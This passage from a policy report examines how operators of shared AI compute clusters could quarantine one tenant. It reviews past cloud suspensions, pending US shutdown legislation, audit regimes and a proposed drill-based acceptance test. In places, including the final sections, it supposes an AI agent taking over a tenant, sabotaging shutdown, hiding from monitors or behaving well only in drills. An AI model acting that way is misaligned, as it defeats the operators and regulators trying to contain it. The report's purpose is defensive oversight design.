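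Parler claimed to have 15 million user accounts and admitted to a backlog of about 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence. Even if each post had come from a different account, those accounts would have made up less than 0.2% of the total. AWS's contract allowed it to suspend either Parler or an individual user, but AWS suspended all of Parler because it had concluded that the company could not police its users.

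On 21 January, the court refused Parler's request to order AWS to restore the service, finding that the contract let AWS suspend or terminate the account immediately upon notice if Parler breached it. *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back* (Rosenblatt, 2021) reported that the company was by then relying on a Russian-owned service for a basic web page. AWS maintained that it had only suspended the account, but a suspension with no prospect of return affects a business much as termination does.

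Microsoft acted much more narrowly in 2025. On 6 August, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled specified subscriptions belonging to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, including cloud storage and AI services. Smith says in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel was unaffected. Microsoft could evidently suspend services to one part of a large customer without suspending the rest.

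But Microsoft acted 50 days after the newspaper's report. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, which carries The Guardian's later coverage, reports that the unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the country within days of the first story. If so, the storage's main contents had been gone for weeks when Microsoft disabled it. AWS also gave Parler at least a day to copy its data. Advance notice is fair to a customer who may be innocent, but it gives the customer time to remove data that a quarantine is meant to keep in place.

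Microsoft also had trouble establishing what the customer was doing. To protect the customer's privacy, it examined financial statements, messages and other business records rather than the stored content. Smith acknowledges that The Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access. The operator of A's cluster could face the same problem, particularly with a bare-metal tenant, and might spend weeks deciding whether to use controls that take minutes to apply.

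### AWS's quarantine for leaked credentials

Providers can take a smaller step when they suspect a thief has a customer's password or access key. AWS searches public places, such as code repositories, for its customers' keys. When it finds one, it automatically restricts what the key can do, then notifies the customer and opens a support case.

AWS publishes the full list of restrictions, which block dozens of actions. Someone with the key can't start virtual machines, create users or delete stored files. They also can't send prompts to models on Bedrock, AWS's hosted inference service. Machines that are already running keep running, and the restrictions don't prevent someone with the key from stopping them.

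This measure, which AWS calls a quarantine, doesn't stop or isolate the customer's work. It applies only to the identity that owns the exposed key, so an intruder with a second identity could carry on. It also depends on the customer's cooperation, since AWS has to ask customers not to remove the restrictions. The rules also block reading stored files, so a program that used the leaked key to load its data would fail, although AWS says it aims to avoid disrupting production work.

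A similar restriction could still be a useful first response to suspicion about tenant A, because imposing it by mistake would harm A far less than a mistaken full suspension would.

### Suspensions of large accelerator tenants

Nobody seems to have published a detailed account of a provider quarantining a large GPU tenant. The closest case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based neocloud that US officials suspected of smuggling NVIDIA chips to China. According to *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* (Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg), Bridge Data Centers ended Megaspeed's contract at a site in Malaysia. In February 2026, Bridge told its lenders that another cloud company would take over the space.

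The article gives Megaspeed's share of the site's power as both 68.4 and 64.8 megawatts, either of which would be enough for tens of thousands of accelerators. Bridge was evicting a company from a building, which is different from stopping its programs. US inspectors had reportedly found servers still in shipping crates at Megaspeed's Malaysian site in late 2024, more than a year before the eviction, so it is unclear how much equipment was running. Tom's Hardware doesn't say how Bridge disconnected the machines, if it had to, or what happened to them afterwards.

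More suspensions may follow soon. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) describes a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires licences for overseas data centres that give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power. Providers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or cut off access, according to *SemiAnalysis* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), a summary of the research firm's findings. Tenants with 90 days' notice can save their work and leave, so most departures will probably be orderly, but a provider that has to remove a large tenant could still record how long each step takes and whether other customers' jobs slow down.

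### Which suspensions become public

| Case | Trigger | What the provider acted on | Speed | Effect on others | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway, 2026 | Automated action, by mistake | Railway's production account, among many others | Immediate, according to Railway | Railway's users lost service | Account access in 9 to 19 minutes or more, full service in about 8 hours |
| Parler, 2021 | Users' violent posts | Whole account | Overnight, after at least a day's notice | Parler's users lost service | Court refused to order it |
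| UniSuper, 2024 | Blank setting | One private cloud | No warning | Members lost online services, but Google reports no effect on other customers | Several days of rebuilding |
| Israeli military unit, 2025 | Newspaper investigation | Specified subscriptions | 50 days after the first report | None reported | None reported |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | Complaint about a phishing site | Whole storage service, by mistake | 2 minutes | Every customer of the service lost access | 59 minutes after the failures began |
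| AWS leaked keys | Key found in public | One user's permissions | Automatic, but AWS gives no time | Running machines continue, but programs that use the key may fail | Customer replaces the key |
| Megaspeed, 2026 | Smuggling investigation | Data-centre contract | More than a year after a US inspection | None reported | None reported |

These cases don't show how often suspensions go wrong, because those that go well rarely become news. Neither the provider nor a customer who broke the rules has any reason to publicise them. Google's action in May 2026 affected many accounts besides Railway's. Most of those suspensions may have been justified, or the customers may have been too small to attract attention. Google could help by publishing how many accounts it suspended that day and how many it later restored.

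Small effects on neighbours can also go unreported, because a customer whose website slowed down for a few seconds during someone else's suspension would probably never learn why. Such disturbances matter more in an AI cluster, where even a brief one can stall a large training job. None of the published accounts describes a provider removing ports from an InfiniBand partition or clearing one tenant's share of a GPU while a neighbour was training on the same equipment.

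## Legal requirements and the proof a regulator could accept

No US law appears to require the operator of an AI cluster to be able to quarantine a single tenant. California's legislature approved a similar requirement in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Two bills introduced in Congress in July 2026 would let the government order an AI system stopped, but they place most of the duties on the companies that build and sell such systems and few or none on the companies that rent out the machines.

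### California's rule for cluster operators

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, dealt mostly with developers, but section 22604 applied to anyone operating a large computing cluster. Paragraph (a)(6) required the operator to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of any resources a customer was using to train or run models. This duty arose when a customer rented enough computing power to train a "covered model", which initially meant one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The operator also had to identify these customers, ask whether they planned to train such a model and keep records for seven years.

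This was close to a quarantine requirement because it covered one customer's resources. But it did not protect other tenants, so an operator could have complied by cutting power to the whole building. The bill required developers, but not operators, to consider whether shutting down a model might disrupt critical infrastructure. It also left "promptly" undefined and did not specify who could order an operator to act.

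It required little proof. Operators had to write policies and give the state's attorney general records on request, but the annual independent audit covered only developers. The maximum penalty for an operator's first violation was $50,000.

The bill would also not have covered most clusters, because it applied only to machines with a combined theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so a cluster would have needed about 50,000 of them. If the 800 accelerators in the running example were H100s, they would reach less than 2% of the threshold.

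Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. SB 53, the developer transparency law he signed a year later, has no equivalent to SB 1047's duty for operators.

### The federal bills of July 2026

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would apply to companies that operate a large AI system and offer it to others as an online service, if they earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. A system counts as large if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. The company would have to maintain the technical ability to stop the system from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend a single account and shut down the whole system.

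The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". Such incidents include an AI system sabotaging a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The bill does not mention stopping a training run, and it would not apply to a company that trains models without offering any to others.

The U.S. Congress's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) explicitly covers training. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations if that activity presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The term roughly means a present or impending danger that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The Secretary could act before such an incident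 occurred. An order could apply to particular people, uses or means of access, so it could stop one customer's use of a model without affecting other customers.

The bills differ on proof. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company must confirm that it has carried out an order, and the government must then check through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. The FRONTIER Act requires each order to include a timeline but creates no specific procedure for checking that the work has stopped. Commerce could require an extra assessment by an independent organisation, but only for the largest developers, which *Congress moves at tech pace* puts at roughly five companies.

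Neither bill requires a rehearsal. The Kill Switch Act sets a penalty of up to $2 million a day for lacking the required abilities, but a company could mistakenly believe it had them until it received its first real order.

| | SB 1047 | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to stop the work | Cluster operators and developers | Companies selling access to large AI systems | Developers, and others who knowingly act with them |
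| Covers training | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Can single out one customer | Yes | Yes, by account | Yes |
| Requires the ability in advance | Yes | Yes | No |
| How the government checks a shutdown | Operator's records on request | Audit, telemetry or inspection after an order | No specific procedure |
| Status in early December 2026 | Vetoed | Introduced, not enacted | Revised, not enacted |

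Congress has moved slowly. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September, with new language on containing models added after the break-in at Hugging Face. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

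In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described two new rivals to Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt work almost immediately, although most of its other measures would take 18 months to begin. Any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

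### Whether the bills cover a hardware landlord

Suppose the operator in the running example only rents out servers, and tenant A uses them to sell access to a large model. SB 1047 would have covered the operator if the cluster were big enough, because it placed the duty on whoever operated the machines. It probably would not have covered a company that owned only the building.

The Kill Switch Act probably doesn't cover this operator, because the operator only rents out servers and A runs the model and offers it to users. CoreWeave's revenue is far above $500 million a year, but a court might not treat rent for machines as revenue from an AI system. If an operator also sells hosted inference, the Act could cover that part of its business. Homeland Security would have to update the bill's definitions every year and might try to extend them to companies that rent out servers, although the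 bill does not list computing infrastructure among the factors to consider.

As written, the bill would therefore require A to be able to suspend its own customers, the sub-tenants, but would not require the operator to be able to suspend A. This gap is serious if intruders or an AI agent have taken over A's systems, because an order sent to A might then achieve nothing, and the operator would be the only company able to stop the machines.

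The FRONTIER Act could reach the operator indirectly. The July text binds the developer and anyone who, with "actual notice" of the order, "acts in concert or participation" with the developer in the suspended work. Federal courts use similar words to decide who must obey an injunction, and they generally look for someone who helps the defendant disobey. An operator that kept A's nodes running after receiving a copy of the order might fit that description, but it could argue that it didn't know which of a bare-metal tenant's programs the order covered. The government could avoid this dispute by serving the order on both A and the operator and identifying the account and the nodes.

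Anyone bound by an order could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day for violating it. Since the bill doesn't require operators to prepare for a quarantine, an operator might have to attempt its first one under threat of that penalty.

### Rules on customers' identity and foreign access

Other measures deal with who may rent computing power. In January 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed a rule requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any that trained a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The rule would also have let the department ban or restrict accounts held by particular foreign customers. The department does not appear to have finalized it.

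The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to foreigners who use American chips over a network. The House passed it in January 2026, but the Senate does not appear to have done so. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, June 2026) reported that lawmakers still considered rented chips a major gap in the controls. They had introduced another bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

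Commerce then issued a rule without waiting for either bill. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a notice from the law firm Wiley Rein, dates the new controls to 16 November. The February 2027 deadline for providers with Chinese customers comes from this rule.

Such rules can give an operator a legal reason to remove A. Better identity checks would also help the operator find a second account under another name. But an operator could comply with all of these rules without showing that it can remove a tenant quickly or that B and C would keep running.

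### Unjustified orders and the right to appeal

A government that can stop one customer could use that power against a lawful business it dislikes. Precise quarantine makes this more tempting because only the targeted tenant would be likely to protest, whereas shutting down a whole cluster would anger every tenant in it.

The Kill Switch Act would require a company to be able to suspend any account that the company or the government identified as likely to break the law or the service's terms. The government could issue an emergency order only after a covered incident, and the action would have to be proportionate. Critics still have some reason for concern, because an official who could flag accounts might put informal pressure on a company without issuing an order.

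An honest official could also make a mistake. Both bills allow appeals, but the order stays in force while an appeal is pending. Under the Kill Switch Act, the company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and the department has five days to decide. If the department doesn't respond, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill sets no expiration date for orders.

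The FRONTIER Act has a longer process with more safeguards. The Secretary can issue a provisional order without warning if the danger is too imminent to give any, but the order lapses after at most 45 days. The developer can request a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order lasts up to 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding of danger. Courts can review final orders, but before a final order is issued they can hear only constitutional challenges. The Secretary must also lift an order once the danger has passed, and must respond within 14 days if a developer asks for it to be lifted.

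These provisions limit but don't prevent the harm from a mistake. Over 45 days, A would lose 518,400 accelerator-hours on its 60 whole nodes. At an assumed $3 per accelerator-hour, that is about $1.6 million, before counting lost customers. A's service might also stay down after the order ended, as Railway's did after Google reversed the suspension.

A larger weakness is that the people affected often can't use the appeal. The Kill Switch Act gives it to the company that receives the order, and the FRONTIER Act gives it to the developer. A user who loses access under an order gets at most a notice. An operator that has to obey because it works with the developer has no right to its own hearing. If a careless quarantine of A stopped B's or C's work, neither bill would give them a specific remedy, so they would have to rely on their contracts or other laws.

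A law designed for quarantine could give the suspended tenant its own quick hearing. It should also forbid the operator from wiping the tenant's data or renting out the tenant's machines until the appeal is over, because otherwise the tenant could win and have nothing to restore. The Kill Switch Act provides part of this protection by requiring the company to preserve a model's weights and telemetry.

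### How existing audits treat shared systems

Regulators and card companies already accept shared computers for payments, government records and banking. Four well-known regimes check those systems in different ways, and a regulator could borrow from each.

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which card companies enforce through contracts, has the most direct test of tenant separation. Its current version requires providers with several customers to commission a penetration test at least every six months, in which a tester takes the position of one customer and tries to break into another's systems. Providers that divide their networks to protect card data must also retest the divisions after any change. The standard requires an annual test of the incident response plan, but a provider can meet that requirement without cutting off a customer. PCI DSS covers only systems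 connected with card data, so an auditor might never examine an InfiniBand network used for training.

FedRAMP is the programme that approves cloud services for US government agencies. Its 2022 guidance on penetration tests covers attacks from one tenant on another, and from a tenant on the provider's management systems. For the most sensitive systems, FedRAMP also requires providers to be able to isolate selected components on demand. This resembles quarantine, but the components don't have to be everything that one tenant uses. An assessor can approve this capability without timing the isolation or measuring its effect on neighbouring tenants.

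The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to design network connections that they can sever instantly to stop a problem from spreading. A bank could satisfy this by showing that it can disconnect itself from a cloud, without showing that the cloud can disconnect the bank. Regulators also select important firms to undergo simulated attacks on their live systems, normally every three years. If testing a shared provider might harm its other customers, DORA allows several financial firms to join a single test that the provider helps to organise.

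SOC 2 is a report by an independent accountant on a company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also examines whether they worked over several months. The accountant mostly inspects samples of evidence, such as records showing that former employees lost their access. The operator describes its own system and chooses the controls that meet the criteria, so a good report doesn't mean that anyone tried to cross from tenant A's part of the cluster into tenant B's.

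| Regime | Main evidence about shared systems | Tests an attack between tenants? | Requires a drill that quarantines one tenant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | Penetration test every six months | Yes, for systems that handle card data | No |
| FedRAMP | Review of controls and penetration tests | Yes | No |
| DORA | Simulated attacks on live systems | Only if the plan for the test includes it | No |
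| SOC 2 | Accountant's review of the operator's controls | Not required | No |

An operator could therefore hold all these approvals and still not know how long it would take to quarantine A. The approvals are useful as entry requirements, because a cluster in which A can already reach B is unlikely to pass a more demanding test.

### An acceptance test for quarantine

A regulator could ask for a drill in which inspectors rent capacity as tenants A, B and C. The operator's security managers would know that drills happen, but the staff on duty would not know when a drill was planned or which account was the target. Having inspectors act as B and C avoids risking a real customer's work.

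The inspectors would install a small program, a beacon, in every part of A's work. Each beacon would try to contact the others once a second by every available route, including storage and the backend network, and also try to reach an internet server that the inspectors control. The time limits below are examples that a regulator would adjust to the danger.

| Criterion | What the inspectors do | Example of a pass |
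|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Hide some of A's work in a queue, on shared nodes, at another site and under a linked account | The operator finds all of it |
| Containment | Record every successful contact by a beacon | No contact after the deadline |
| Non-interference | Time every training step for B and C, and compare it with periods when nobody touches A | No crash, no exposed data, and no step more than 5% slower than the slowest in the comparison periods |
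| Speed | Deliver the order at a random hour and time the last beacon to fall silent | Five minutes |
| Reversibility | Lift the order and compare A's files and settings with copies made beforehand | Everything matches, and A is running again within four hours |
| Verifiability | Reach a verdict using only evidence that the operator cannot alter | The verdict agrees with the beacons |

A five-minute deadline is demanding but plausible. At default settings, the documented delays before NVIDIA's network changes begin total at most 90 seconds. That leaves at least three and a half minutes for a person to read the order, confirm it is genuine and select the right tenant, and for the changes to take effect.

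Verifiability needs particular care because a real suspect won't install the regulator's beacons, so inspectors would have to depend on outside evidence. They could put their own meters on the power supply to A's racks, read traffic counters from the switches, or themselves run the service that checks each server's attestation. In a drill, they can compare this evidence with the beacons to learn how far to trust it. If the meters showed that A had stopped while three beacons were still active, the regulator would know not to rely on the meters alone.

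The operator should have to pass one test for switching A off and another for disconnecting A while preserving its memory, because the two procedures use different controls. If the operator plans to leave A's programs running on nodes shared with C, the inspectors should also try to send a short message from A to C through the shared hardware.

In some drills, A should resist. The inspectors could ignore requests to shut down, exempt their pods from eviction, copy passwords in advance or try to crash C's programs when the quarantine begins. The operator wouldn't know which drills included resistance.

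### How many drills are enough

One successful drill proves that quarantine can work but is little evidence of how often it fails. Suppose a drill fails if it misses any of the six criteria, and let p be the true chance of failure. The chance that n independent drills all succeed is then (1 − p)^n.

The rough 3/n rule for a clean record comes from an exact formula, in which the 95% upper bound is the value of p that would give a clean record only a 5% chance of occurring:

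(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 59, this gives 4.95%, so 59 successes in a row support the claim that the failure rate is below 5%. Supporting the claim that it is below 1% takes 299 successes in a row.

| Successful drills, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at one drill a week |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 1 month |
| 12 | 22% | 3 months |
| 59 | 5% | 14 months |
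| 299 | 1% | Nearly 6 years |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 57 years |

After a year of quarterly drills, an operator would have weak evidence even if every drill succeeded. Full drills could not realistically give a regulator confidence at the 0.1% level.

The test can also reject good operators. One with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of completing 59 drills without a failure. The regulator could instead require 93 drills and allow one failure, which still supports a 5% bound on the failure rate and raises this operator's chance of passing to 76%. The regulator has to choose the rule beforehand, because if operators could keep running drills and submit only their best series, almost anyone would pass eventually.

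If each drill occupied A's 60 whole nodes for one hour, 59 drills would use 28,320 accelerator-hours, worth about $85,000 at $3 each. That is more than SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first violation, so some operators might have preferred to risk the fine. An operator could reduce the cost by running drills on new nodes before any customer uses them.

The formula assumes that each drill independently samples the conditions of a real quarantine. Fifty-nine drills run in one weekend with the same staff and settings do not meet that condition. They would all miss a problem that appears only when the one engineer who knows the BMC passwords is on holiday. Spreading the drills over different hours, shifts and loads helps.

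A configuration change also breaks the assumption, because the earlier drills were run on a system that no longer exists. Suppose the operator updates its software every week, and each update has a 1% chance of silently disabling part of the quarantine. After 26 weeks without a new drill, the chance that something is broken is 1 − 0.99^26, or about 23%, however good the original record was. A certificate should therefore expire, and a change to the DPU software, the subnet manager, the scheduler or the way the operator divides GPUs should trigger new drills. Between drills, daily automatic checks could confirm, for example, that every BMC still responds and that no tenant's port is a full member of the default partition.

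An adversary causes a deeper problem because it looks for the one case in which quarantine fails and creates it deliberately. Suppose the operator's tools overlook any machine that A started through a particular interface. If random drills use that interface once in 1,000 attempts, 299 drills would probably miss the flaw, but an attacker who knew about it would succeed every time. The 1% bound would therefore apply to accidents but not to this attacker. Software that could recognise a drill might also cooperate in every one and resist only a real order.

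A regulator would learn more from having several independent teams attack the quarantine than from repeating the same drill. Each team would get full control of A's nodes, a few weeks to prepare and a payment for each way it finds to escape or to harm B and C. The regulator should report which attacks the teams tried and how long they had, separately from the failure rate in ordinary drills. After each successful attack, the operator would repair the flaw, add the attack to its regular drills and restart the drill count from zero.
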